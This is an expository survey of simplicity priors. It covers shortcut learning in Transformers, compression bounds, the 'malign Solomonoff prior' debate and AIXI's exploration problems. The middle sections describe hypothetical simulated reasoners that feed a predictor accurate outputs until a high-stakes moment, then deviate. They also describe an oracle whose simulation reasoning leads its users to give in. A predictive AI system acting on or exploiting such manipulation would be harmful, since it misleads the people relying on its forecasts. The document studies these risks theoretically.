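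Even when the correct next step depends only on the current subproblem, a predictor that reads the full text may use something outside the subproblem, such as an earlier number that always matched the answer in training. It must do so if it fits the training data and is shorter than every rule that also fits but reads only the subproblem. A theorem shows that such a predictor gets at least one training case right in the full text but wrong when the same subproblem appears alone.

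To prove this, suppose the predictor gave the same answers to the training subproblems alone as in the full text. Applying it to the subproblems alone would then be a fitting rule of the restricted kind, no longer than the predictor itself. This is a contradiction, because every fitting rule of that kind is longer. For example, if a predictor of the full text takes 12 bits and the shortest fitting rule for subproblems takes 20, the predictor must fail on at least one training subproblem when given it alone.

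The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a learner can pick up a rule that depends on the surroundings even when no shorter shortcut exists. If the training data include each subproblem on its own, any predictor of the full text that fits the data is at least as long as the shortest restricted rule.

Yang and colleagues study a remedy in which the predictor can read only the subproblem. This amounts to changing the description language, so that a predictor's length is that of the shortest rule that produces its answers from the subproblem alone. Predictors that use anything else have infinite length and therefore zero weight, which excludes the 12-bit shortcut before any data arrive. A restricted predictor that fits the training data is also right whenever a familiar subproblem appears in new surroundings, but it is not guaranteed to be right on new subproblems.

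Within the training distribution, the restriction makes little difference to the earlier error bound. A Transformer that reads the full text can find the current subproblem and apply the same rule to it. Yang and colleagues prove that this takes only a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters.

Whoever restricts the language has to know what the predictor can safely ignore. If a line at the top of the text changed the arithmetic from modulo 10 to modulo 7, the correct rule would depend on that line. The restricted language would give that rule infinite length, so no amount of data could recover it. In *How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, Yang, Li and colleagues ask more generally which hypotheses the available information makes simple.

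### Arithmetic with and without the full trace

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained two Transformers on the same arithmetic expressions, evaluated modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the steps give 4, then 6, then 7. Each network had six layers and about 11 million parameters. One received the full trace, a record of every subproblem and answer so far. The other received only the current subproblem and the answers returned to it. Some functions call themselves, so even a short expression can produce a long trace.

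The network with isolated subproblems needed fewer examples to learn to handle new expressions from the same generator, but the full-trace network caught up. The researchers then trained both networks only on traces of up to 595 tokens (the units of text that the networks read) and tested them on longer traces.

| Trace length, relative to the training limit | Isolated subproblems | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
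| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| more than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On the longest traces, the full-trace network was about as accurate as guessing among ten digits. The other network also got worse, partly because some subproblems were longer than any in training. When the researchers left those cases out, its accuracy on the longest traces was 85.0 percent.

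In a separate test, the training expressions had at most ten levels of nested subproblems. The full-trace network became steadily less accurate at greater depths, while the other network remained highly accurate even at more than twice the training depth. No subproblem in this test was longer than those in training.

Both networks learn a separate set of numbers for each position in a text, and a long trace uses positions that no training trace had reached. That could cause a collapse even in a network that had learned the right steps, so these results alone do not show that the full-trace network had learned a shortcut.

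Yang and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts in the training data and checked whether the errors followed them. In one, a subproblem returns a digit z, and the expression raises z to the fourth power and adds a second number chosen so that the answer is z again. If z is 3, the fourth power ends in 1 and the second number is 2, so the answer is 3. The full-trace network can copy z from earlier in the trace, but the other network sees only the 1 and the 2. In the test, the second number is random. If z is 3 and the second number is 6, the correct answer is 7, but copying z still gives 3.

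Both networks scored 100 percent on new expressions while the shortcut still worked. When it stopped working, the network with isolated subproblems scored 87.3 percent and the full-trace network scored 7.0 percent. The full-trace network gave the copied digit in 92.7 percent of cases, compared with about 10 percent expected from random digits.

In another construction, the answer was "true" or "false" and could be predicted from whether its position in the trace was odd or even. The test reversed this relationship. The full-trace network scored 9.7 percent, where random guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so it must have used the position. Across all six constructions, the network's answers matched the shortcut in 69.7 to 99.3 percent of cases. The match was weakest for sums that depended on positions in the trace, where a noticeable share of the errors fit neither the intended rule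 nor the shortcut.

This is strong evidence that the networks use shortcuts when their inputs reveal them, but weaker evidence that description length explains why, because nobody measured the lengths of the learned rules. The researchers also made sure that the isolated subproblems did not reveal the shortcut. When a subproblem contained an equivalent clue, the restricted network could learn the shortcut too.

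### How more data can change the choice

The planted shortcuts fit the training data perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not make a learner less likely to adopt them. Many real shortcuts are right only most of the time. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, study these by scoring each rule on the sum of its description length, which is fixed, and its total log loss, which grows with the number of examples.

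Suppose an image classifier can use the color of a handwritten digit, its shape, or its shape together with a watermark that depends on where the image came from. With made-up lengths and losses, the totals in bits could be:

| Rule | Length | Loss per example | Total for 500 | Total for 5,000 | Total for 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| color | 50 | 0.30 | 200 | 1,550 | 15,050 |
| shape | 200 | 0.15 | 275 | 950 | 7,700 |
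| shape and watermark | 1,200 | 0.10 | 1,250 | 1,700 | 6,200 |

The color rule has the lowest total description length at first. After 1,000 examples, the shape rule has a lower total because the 0.15 bits it saves per example add up to more than its 150 extra bits. After 20,000 examples, the rule with the watermark has the lowest total. If the colors and watermarks change in later use, only the shape rule still works, so either too little or too much training data can lead to a rule that fails.

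Marty and colleagues tested this with images of digits that carried such colors and watermarks. They varied how reliable the clues were and how many watermark patterns a network had to memorize. For each setting, they predicted how many examples a network would need before it switched from one clue to another, then trained networks on different amounts of data to find the actual number. The predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

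The lengths in these predictions also came from networks. To estimate the length of a rule, the researchers trained networks on data where only one clue was informative and added up the extra log loss before the networks learned the rule. A "short" rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns quickly. The experiment shows that learning speeds for separate clues predict which clue the networks use when several are present, but not that the same rule would be short in another description language.

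### Compression and generalization

A similar calculation can indicate how well a network will do on new data from the same source. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) add up the log loss on each block of training labels just before the network learns from it. They then subtract the final network's loss on all those labels and call the difference the regret. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained parameters, in a code based on how often training produces each set of parameters. This leads to a bound on the error rate for new data.

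Across 540 networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. An earlier estimate of how much information the parameters hold about the training data had a correlation of only 0.08 with that gap. The correlations with regret also exceeded 0.9 for 99 networks trained on the related CIFAR-100 collection.

The conditions exclude networks that fit the training data badly and those whose parameters almost completely identify the training labels. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks, all of which had failed to learn the training data, had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on a description length.

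In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract the loss on test data instead. The two measures differ when a network memorizes. Suppose it learns 1,000 random labels, each 0 or 1, and still gives both labels equal probability on new inputs. The total loss from predicting the training labels in advance is about 1,000 bits. The final training loss is near zero, so the regret is also about 1,000 bits. The network has learned nothing that helps with new cases, so its test loss is one bit per label and the excess description length is near zero.

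In both papers, the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so neither measure can detect a shortcut that works throughout that distribution. The network that copied z would get full credit for having learned something general. Donoway and colleagues also show that structure learned on rare inputs adds to the expected improvement only in proportion to the frequency of those inputs. A rule that saves 10 bits on an input that appears once in a million cases lowers the average loss by 0.00001 bits, and it does not lower the average at all if the input never appears.

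## Hypotheses that contain reasoners who care about the prediction

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior contains predictors that would fail on purpose, unlike the shortcuts in the arithmetic experiments, which failed because conditions changed. Some short programs describe whole universes, and some of those universes have intelligent inhabitants. The inhabitants could work out that someone elsewhere is using their program's output as a forecast. They could then make the output match that person's data until a false forecast would lead to a decision they want. In this debate, a prior is "malign" if it gives such programs enough weight to influence decisions.

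### Four ways to predict a typist

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) considers a forecaster who uses the prior to predict what a person will type next. One candidate program simulates the person and the room. A second simulates the Earth, a third simulates the universe from its beginning, and both output what that person types. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and outputs what the person types in their simulation.

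Running time does not count toward description length, so a program that simulates the universe can be shorter than one that simulates the Earth. Charlie Steiner, another participant in the debate, has estimated the sizes involved. The Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, and writing down their states would take something like 10^51 bits. A person's senses deliver only about 10^16 bits in 80 years, so a direct description of the Earth is far longer than the data it should explain. The laws and starting conditions of the universe might take only a few hundred bits.

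The fourth program is indirect, but the shortest program in a language is sometimes an indirect one. Xu imagines a version of Python in which every letter of a command must appear ten times in a row, so a program of 1,000 letters would take 10,000. But Python has a command, "exec", that runs any quoted text as ordinary Python. Writing "exec" with each letter repeated, followed by the normal program in quotation marks, takes only about 1,044 characters. Similarly, a program that reaches the typist through a very simple universe that happens to simulate ours might be shorter than one that goes through our own universe directly.

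A program that describes a universe must also specify an output channel, a rule for turning events in that universe into bits. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The channel could be the state of one cell at regular intervals. Inhabitants who understood their own physics could list the simplest channels and take control of the cells those channels use.

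Xu argues that the program contains only physical laws, a starting state and a channel, and that the inhabitants decide to deviate through their own reasoning, so the deviation is not written into the program. This is Xu's reply to the objection that a predictor which is right for n bits and then deviates must be longer than one that stays right, just as "ten 0s, then 1s" is longer than "always 0" in Plain.

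### Counting the bits

An ordinary physical hypothesis has to specify the laws of our universe and then locate the observer's data within it. The rival has to specify its own laws, an output channel, and which of many possible forecasts the inhabitants are imitating. If they divide their efforts equally among N forecasts, each gets 1/N of the weight, which adds log2 N bits. With made-up numbers:

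| | Physical hypothesis | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| laws and starting conditions | 300 | 300 |
| locating the sensor | 100 | – |
| output channel | – | 40 |
| singling out this forecast | – | 50 |
| total | 400 | 390 |

Suppose both hypotheses have matched every bit so far. The physical one predicts that the next bit is 0, but the rival's inhabitants have chosen this moment to output a 1. The rival is 10 bits shorter, so it is favored by 1,024 to 1, and a mixture of the two assigns a probability of 0.001 to a 0. If the inhabitants had a million times as many targets, singling out this forecast would take 70 bits instead of 50. The rival would then be 10 bits longer than the physical hypothesis, and the mixture would assign a probability of 0.999 to a 0.

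Past data cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, and a further billion bits on which they agree would leave the odds at 1,024 to 1. The data can distinguish them only after their predictions differ, and by then the forecast has already influenced the decision. The bound on total log loss still holds, so if the physical hypothesis is true, all such deviations together add at most 400 bits of log loss. That is enough for about 40 forecasts that give the true outcome a probability of 0.001.

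Ten bits is a small margin compared with the uncertainty in the lengths. Xu estimates a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with about 6 bytes for the rule of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the channel, but gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Eight bytes can specify a pattern of 8 by 8 cells, and nobody has shown that a pattern of that size can lead to intelligent life. The rule takes between 6 and 96 bytes depending on the language, a difference of 720 bits. Xu uses the smallest figure because inhabitants would concentrate on forecasters whose language gives their universe a short description. But a forecaster who has already settled on a language has to use the lengths in that language.

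Choosing targets in this way is part of what Xu calls the "anthropic update". Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a language that favors a given set of inhabitants. If the inhabitants ignore all the others, each remaining target takes 20 to 30 fewer bits to specify. If they also ignore all but the most important thousandth of decisions, it takes another 10 fewer. The physical hypothesis isn't shortened in this way, because it has to specify one sensor among everything in the universe, whether or not anything important depends on that sensor.

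### Picking out one user

Steiner at first expected the prior to be mostly safe, because he thought the few simple universes could not manipulate so many complicated ones. He changed his mind after estimating the description lengths. He estimated that the two universes take roughly the same number of bits, that the rules for reading data from them do too, and that the main difference is in the code that singles out one observer.

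Under the physical hypothesis, this code must distinguish the observer's computer from every other computer of the same design. It may be very long, because quantum physics gives the world many branches in which similar computers hold different memories. Under the rival hypothesis, the code must distinguish the observer's computer only from others that use the Solomonoff prior. If there are 2^100 similar computers and only one ever uses the prior, the rival's code is about 100 bits shorter. If all of them use it, the rival's code is no shorter, and the rival must still include a description of a second universe. The most exposed person is therefore the first in a universe to consult the prior about a decision with large consequences.

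Steiner nevertheless considers the problem mostly a curiosity. Nobody has a device that computes the Solomonoff prior, and practical methods give no weight to worlds they cannot simulate.

### Could the inhabitants carry it out?

Inhabitants cannot see what their program outputs, so they have to guess which events the channel records and whether a live cell counts as a 1 or a 0. Many simple channels also start at the first moment of the universe, long before anyone could control them. Xu answers that the physical hypothesis has this problem too, since a camera on Earth is not a simple place to start reading either. A program can specify a late starting time in few bits if the number has a short description. Inhabitants can also use many channels at once, and a wrong guess about one does them little harm.

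Rival civilizations might want opposite decisions and cancel each other out. Xu suggests that if 100 of them have equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1 percent. Each would lose about 6.6 bits of weight, and usually at most one would act. Simulating other universes might also take more effort than the influence is worth, which Xu treats as an open empirical question.

*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a more basic difficulty. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so the inhabitants of a computable universe cannot compute it or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can only study people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would favor fast programs, because its users have to wait for the answers, and would therefore give little weight to a slow program that simulates a universe. On this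 view, the inhabitants can influence the exact prior, but they can only predict how people use the substitute, which they cannot influence.

Self-simulation causes a related problem. If the substitute does run the inhabitants' own program, their simulation of its users contains a slower copy of their own world. If the copy runs a thousand times slower, it has reached only step one billion when the original reaches step one trillion. The inhabitants may therefore learn which of their actions the users read as a forecast only long after taking it.

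A commenter on the post replies that manipulation does not require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials trust without simulating the government. Chess programs likewise choose good moves while treating their opponents' later replies as random. nostalgebraist answers that small errors could still change the outcome completely. The simulated users contain simulated inhabitants who rely on a cruder approximation, those inhabitants simulate still cruder users, and nobody has shown where the series leads.

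Reflective oracles, which answer at random when a question would otherwise refer to itself paradoxically, would remove this regress. But another commenter points out that inhabitants who react to the oracle's answers might then be able to send only random noise. No one in the exchange has a formal model that settles the matter. nostalgebraist's objection therefore doesn't change the description lengths, but it means we can't assume that clever inhabitants would know how to use them.

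### The argument without program lengths

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the debate has focused on the wrong part. In his story, humanity builds an extremely capable oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. During a dispute with an alien civilization, people ask it two questions: whether their president will approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and whether the president will approve if they give in.

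Ordinary reasoning suggests that war would leave the president more satisfied than giving in. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulations for every real case. It also concludes that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, and so would show it an approving president only if it had advised giving in. The oracle therefore predicts that giving in will lead to approval, and the humans in the real case lose territory.

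This argument does not depend on measuring description length. Matolcsi argues that the Solomonoff version replaces many simulations with a single simulation in a place that has a short description. If he is right, changing the description language might change which simulators matter but would not remove the problem for a sufficiently capable forecaster.

He himself attributes the problem to people asking for a probability when they needed an expected value, which also counts how much depends on the decision in each case. Suppose the oracle gives a probability of only 0.001 to being in the real world, but the decision matters a million times as much there. The real world then accounts for about 99.9 percent of what is at stake, so people should choose as if they were in it. Using expected value can correct the decision, but the forecast still gives the real outcome a low probability. Someone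 must also specify how much each case matters, because a length-based prior does not.

### Wyeth's partial change of mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains why he no longer holds his earlier view that there was no attack at all. He had thought that if the best available reasoning implies that we may be in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously, whoever benefits. He then realized that the Solomonoff prior leaves out our knowledge that anyone forecasting events in our universe is part of it. The prior covers only programs that produce strings and does not specify that a computer or a brain receives the string, so the data could equally come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust.

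The physical hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data reach a sensor attached to a forecaster. The rival hypothesis already implies most of this information, because its inhabitants are interested only in decision-makers. Wyeth says the resulting surprise at being inside a robot seems inappropriate, and accepts that it could give the rival an undeserved advantage.

He quotes a calculation by Wei Dai that compares the lengths directly. Call our universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria, and suppose that both have the same laws. K again stands for the length of the shortest program:

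real planet: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start, given the laws) + K(pointer to the planet)

simulated planet: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start, given the laws) + K(pointer to the simulation)

The simulators and their machines add nothing to the second sum, because they arise as Adversaria develops. Dai supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations. The Solomonoff prior adds up the weights of all programs, so even if each simulation took 20 more bits to specify than the real planet, together they would outweigh it by nearly a million to one.

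This depends on the length of the pointers. At most 2^k simulations can have pointers of k bits or fewer, so a trillion simulations can each have a pointer as short as the real planet's only if the planet's pointer is at least about 40 bits long. It may well be that long, but the number of simulations adds no weight unless each one also has a short pointer.

In Wyeth's analysis, Adversaria's position weakens over time because a complete hypothesis must also specify when the simulators intervene, and few moments have short descriptions. Among the first 2^30 moments, at most about 0.1 percent can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind, although the fear could persist for many years and return at important moments. Dai expects time to help Predictoria less, because simulators could stop each altered simulation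 and start a new one from the latest unaltered record.

Wyeth still has many reservations. Adversaria has to be simple and must produce intelligent life without a special instruction to do so, since a program that defined intelligence could use the definition to locate the real forecaster. Life must also appear early, because specifying a late time may take a long pointer. The inhabitants need a great deal of computing power, a strong desire to influence other universes, and perhaps a way to coordinate with rival simulators. If six such conditions each held independently in only a quarter of otherwise suitable universes, together they would take away 12 bits, more than the rival's lead in the table above.

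He compares the argument to "I think, therefore God exists", in which a thinking being infers a creator with a personal interest in thinking beings. He now believes that Solomonoff induction would take such reasoning more seriously than people should. He still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

### The speed prior

All these rivals depend on the prior ignoring how long programs take to run. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, gives slower programs less weight. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a version that gives a program of length L the weight 2^(-L)/t, where t is the number of steps it takes to print the data. This equals 2^(-(L + log2 t)), so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit of length. Schmidhuber's original weight is roughly 2^(-2L)/t, which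 counts each bit of length twice.

Suppose that simulating our universe takes 2^300 steps and that the rival takes about a billion times as long. A third program models only the sensor and its surroundings. It is longer but much faster:

| | Length | log2 of running time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulate our universe | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| rival universe that simulates ours | 390 | 330 | 720 |
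| model of the surroundings | 600 | 40 | 640 |

The rival ranks first and the local model last when only length counts. When running time also counts, the local model leads the rival by 80 bits, but it also leads the true physics by 60 bits. If the local model leaves out something that has not yet affected the data, such as a distant storm, the storm will have almost no influence on the mixture's predictions until its effects arrive. The running-time penalty does little to separate the rival from the true physics, because it adds only 30 bits for being a billion times slower.

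Unlike the earlier priors, this one can change the odds between two programs that both keep fitting the data. Suppose one program takes n^2 steps to print n bits, and another takes n^3 steps but is 30 bits shorter. After a million bits, the odds still favor the slower program by about 1,074 to 1. After a trillion, they favor the faster one by about 931 to 1. Filan and colleagues prove that if a program fits the data and its running time grows more slowly than some fixed rate, the combined share of all programs slower than that rate tends to zero. This effect does not apply to a program that is slower only by a constant factor.

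Predictions become less accurate because the true program also loses weight as it runs. If that program is L bits long and takes t(n) steps to print n bits, the mixture's total log loss is at most L + log2 t(n), instead of L. For a 100-bit program that takes n^2 steps, the bound is about 140 bits after a million observations and 180 after a trillion. If the program takes 2^n steps, the bound grows by one bit per observation, which is no better than guessing.

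Filan and colleagues show that their predictor makes at most on the order of log n errors on the first n symbols of any deterministic sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For random sources whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, the expected extra loss over a forecaster who knows the source is at most of order √(n log n), so the extra loss per prediction tends to zero. Both guarantees cover only sources that are fast to compute. An algorithm can approximate their prior to any desired accuracy, but a version of Putnam's argument shows that no algorithm can do so in polynomial time.

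It is also unclear whether penalizing running time removes malign programs. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a "zoo Earth" hypothesis, in which aliens keep the Earth inside a larger world. A speed prior would penalize the larger world, but the author does not expect the speed prior itself to solve the problem. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program can contain slower parts. For example, searching for a neural network and then using it may be a quick way to classify images. Restricting the search to fast networks could take longer than accepting a slow one, and the slow one might have time to do its own reasoning.

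A strict limit on program length and running time raises a similar difficulty. In the discussion below Wyeth's post, one commenter favors such a limit because the usual error bound still holds relative to every program within it. Another replies that computing our own universe would far exceed the limit. The search might then settle on a program that is itself a general learner, with a prior and perhaps goals of its own. The error bound would not prevent that program from waiting for an important forecast before deviating.

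## An agent whose prior keeps it from gathering the deciding data

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses, called environments, are predictors that give a probability for each possible observation and reward, based on the actions and results so far. AIXI weights the environments by description length and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the mixture, counting later rewards less than earlier ones. No algorithm can compute its choices exactly.

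*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the prior's weights. AIXI may still do badly in a particular environment. The convergence theorem for forecasters assumes that the data arrive whatever the learner does, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never get the data that would correct its prior.

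### A prior that punishes every departure

Suppose an agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions) earns a reward of 0.5 per step. In a harmless environment, an alternative policy would earn 1 per step. In a punishing environment, any departure from the current policy reduces the reward to 0 from then on. The agent's prior gives the punishing environment a probability of 0.9.

| | Probability | Reward for staying | Reward for departing |
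|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| punishing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| expected | | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The agent stays, and both environments give the same results when it does, so the odds are still 9 to 1 after a million steps. A forecaster with the same prior who watched someone else depart and earn 1 would have a one-time log loss of 3.3 bits and then know the answer. If the environment is harmless, the agent instead gives up 0.5 per step forever.

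Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call this kind of prior "dogmatic" and show that a universal language can produce one for any computable policy. Their construction amounts to adding prefixes to the programs of an ordinary language. If a program begins with 0, the rest of it runs as usual until the agent first departs from the policy, after which the reward is 0 forever. If a program begins with four ones, the rest of it runs as usual whatever the agent does. Each ordinary environment therefore takes four extra bits and its punishing version takes only one, so the punishing version has eight times the weight. Nothing the agent sees while following the policy can change that ratio.

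In an ordinary programming language, an environment that punishes departures from a given policy usually takes a longer program than an otherwise identical environment that doesn't, because the program also has to describe the policy and the punishment. If this takes 20 extra bits, the agent gives punishment a probability of about one in a million and tries the alternative at once.

By the theorem, for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal language that makes π's next action the only optimal one after every history in which the agent has followed π and π's expected future reward under the original mixture is above ε. This reward is a discounted average, so it lies between 0 and 1. The environments without the punishment keep a combined weight of ε/(1+ε), so departing from π is worth at most that much, which is less than ε. The agent in the table would likewise depart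 only if its current policy were worth less than 0.1.

The original proof treats the whole mixture as one of the hypotheses. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the result to classes that do not contain the mixture, by pairing each environment with a punishing version of it that has a much higher weight.

Requiring short translators does not reliably exclude such languages. A four-bit translator is enough to run ordinary programs in the language above. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so it is short if the policy is simple, such as "do nothing".

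A prior that does a forecaster no harm can ruin an agent. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy that the prior protects is right on every third bit and wrong on the others. The agent then does worse than random guessing. This happens only if the agent looks ahead. When AIXI counts only the next reward, later punishment for leaving the policy cannot deter it, and it predicts well. Dogmatic priors also fail to keep the agent on the protected policy when every hypothesis lets it get from any state to any other and its horizon keeps growing, because no punishment is then permanent.

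### Optimality relative to the language

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem for description lengths. They assume bounded rewards, finitely many possible actions and observations, and discount weights with a finite sum. They then prove that for any computable policy and any ε > 0, some language makes AIXI's expected reward differ from that policy's by less than ε in every environment. AIXI only has to copy the policy for a limited time, because later rewards add little to the total. For example, if each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after the first 44 steps makes up less than 1 percent of the total.

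If the agent has a finite lifetime, the result covers every policy, computable or not. Each is the only optimal policy in some language, at least for histories where the agent has followed it. Another language makes all policies equally good. With two possible actions and a lifetime of m steps, every program in that language starts with m extra bits, one for each step, and the machine reverses the agent's action at each step whose bit is 1. All settings of these bits have equal weight, so every sequence of actions has the same expected results. Leike and Hutter consider this language unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than m bits. The language also has to be redesigned if the agent's lifetime increases.

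Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy if the class contains all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as π does and 0 forever to any other, so the rival does worse than π there. The proof doesn't use the prior's weights, so it holds for every language used to measure description length.

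In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the length-based prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the agent and the measure use the same language. If they use different ones, Leike and Hutter prove that the ranking can be almost anything:

- For any language used in the measure, AIXI with some other language scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
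- For any version of AIXI, some measure gives it at most ε and gives the best policy at least 1 − ε.
- Any computable policy, including "do nothing", is within ε of the highest score in some language.

The second result comes from giving nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If that weight is 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

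### Making the agent explore

AIXI can stop exploring even without a dogmatic prior. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but has a prior probability of one half of never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent then has no reason to try again, even if the second action starts giving rewards at step 101.

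According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, some researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of the goal. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best it could get from its current position to tend to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap over time. No deterministic agent can achieve the strong version in all computable environments, so AIXI would need randomness as well as more exploration to achieve it.

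Random exploration at a rate that falls like 1/t is not enough, because some opportunities may arise only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent would probably miss nearly all of them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, instead make the probability of exploring proportional to the expected information gain, up to a cap. In the example with the punishing environment, one departure would show which environment is real, for an expected gain of 0.47 bits. This gain does not shrink while the agent stays, so the agent eventually departs. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if its horizon is bounded. The prior can come from any language, as long as it gives the true environment a positive weight and has finite entropy, which limits the total information left to gain.

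*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a slightly weaker guarantee for a much simpler rule. Its agent predicts its own future rewards directly, without a model of the environment, and takes a random action with a fixed probability. For any ε > 0, suitable settings eventually keep the agent within ε of the best possible expected reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows at most one random exploration step in a thousand, but these steps never stop. The agent's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its own future rewards, which reflective oracles make possible. The agent must also gather its own data, because when it learns from another policy's actions, it can fail in cases where AIXI would succeed.

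*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes another remedy, an optimistic agent that acts on whichever remaining hypothesis predicts the highest reward. In the example, it picks the harmless environment and departs immediately, whatever the prior weights. If the true environment is one of finitely many deterministic ones, the agent acts optimally from some point on. With ten environments and a discount factor of 0.9, it falls short of the best possible value by more than a tenth of the maximum on at most about 230 steps. For random environments, the agent discards a hypothesis when it gives the data less than a fraction z of the probability that the best hypothesis gives them. With N environments, the agent ends up as close to optimal as desired with a probability of at least 1 − z(N − 1). These results do not cover the infinite class of all programs.

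Thompson sampling does cover it. The agent draws an environment from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment over one planning horizon, then draws again. In the example, it draws the harmless environment one time in ten, so it departs after ten draws on average. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value tends to zero for any countable class that contains the true environment. The guarantee holds in every language, but the language still affects how long the agent takes to depart. If the harmless environment had a weight of one in a million, the first departure would take a million draws on average.

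Exploration can also reduce reward. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one option is known to give a reward of 0.99. Of 100 other options, one gives 1 and the rest give 0. Over 100 steps, always taking the known option yields 1 less in total than always taking the best one. Thompson sampling yields about 50 less, because it tries the other options until it finds the best one.

### When a mistake is permanent

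In the example, all of these remedies eventually make the agent depart. If the punishing environment is the real one, the agent then earns 0 forever instead of 0.5. The guarantees still hold, because they compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, and after the departure every policy earns 0. Staying is the right choice if the prior of 0.9 reflects real knowledge, but a serious mistake if the prior is only a product of the language, and the agent cannot tell which is true from anything it observes while it stays.

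A stricter measure is regret in rewards, which is how much less total reward the agent earns than if it had followed the best policy from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's regret per step tends to zero, provided that the agent can recover from its mistakes and its horizon grows slowly enough. Without some such assumption, no method can guarantee this. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that, with no other information, can only guess which of two actions leads to high rewards forever and which leads to low rewards forever.

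Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove a more general result about agents that satisfy the strong version of asymptotic optimality. If the true environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever, then for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either bring it about or lose all further opportunities to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second state "incapacitated".

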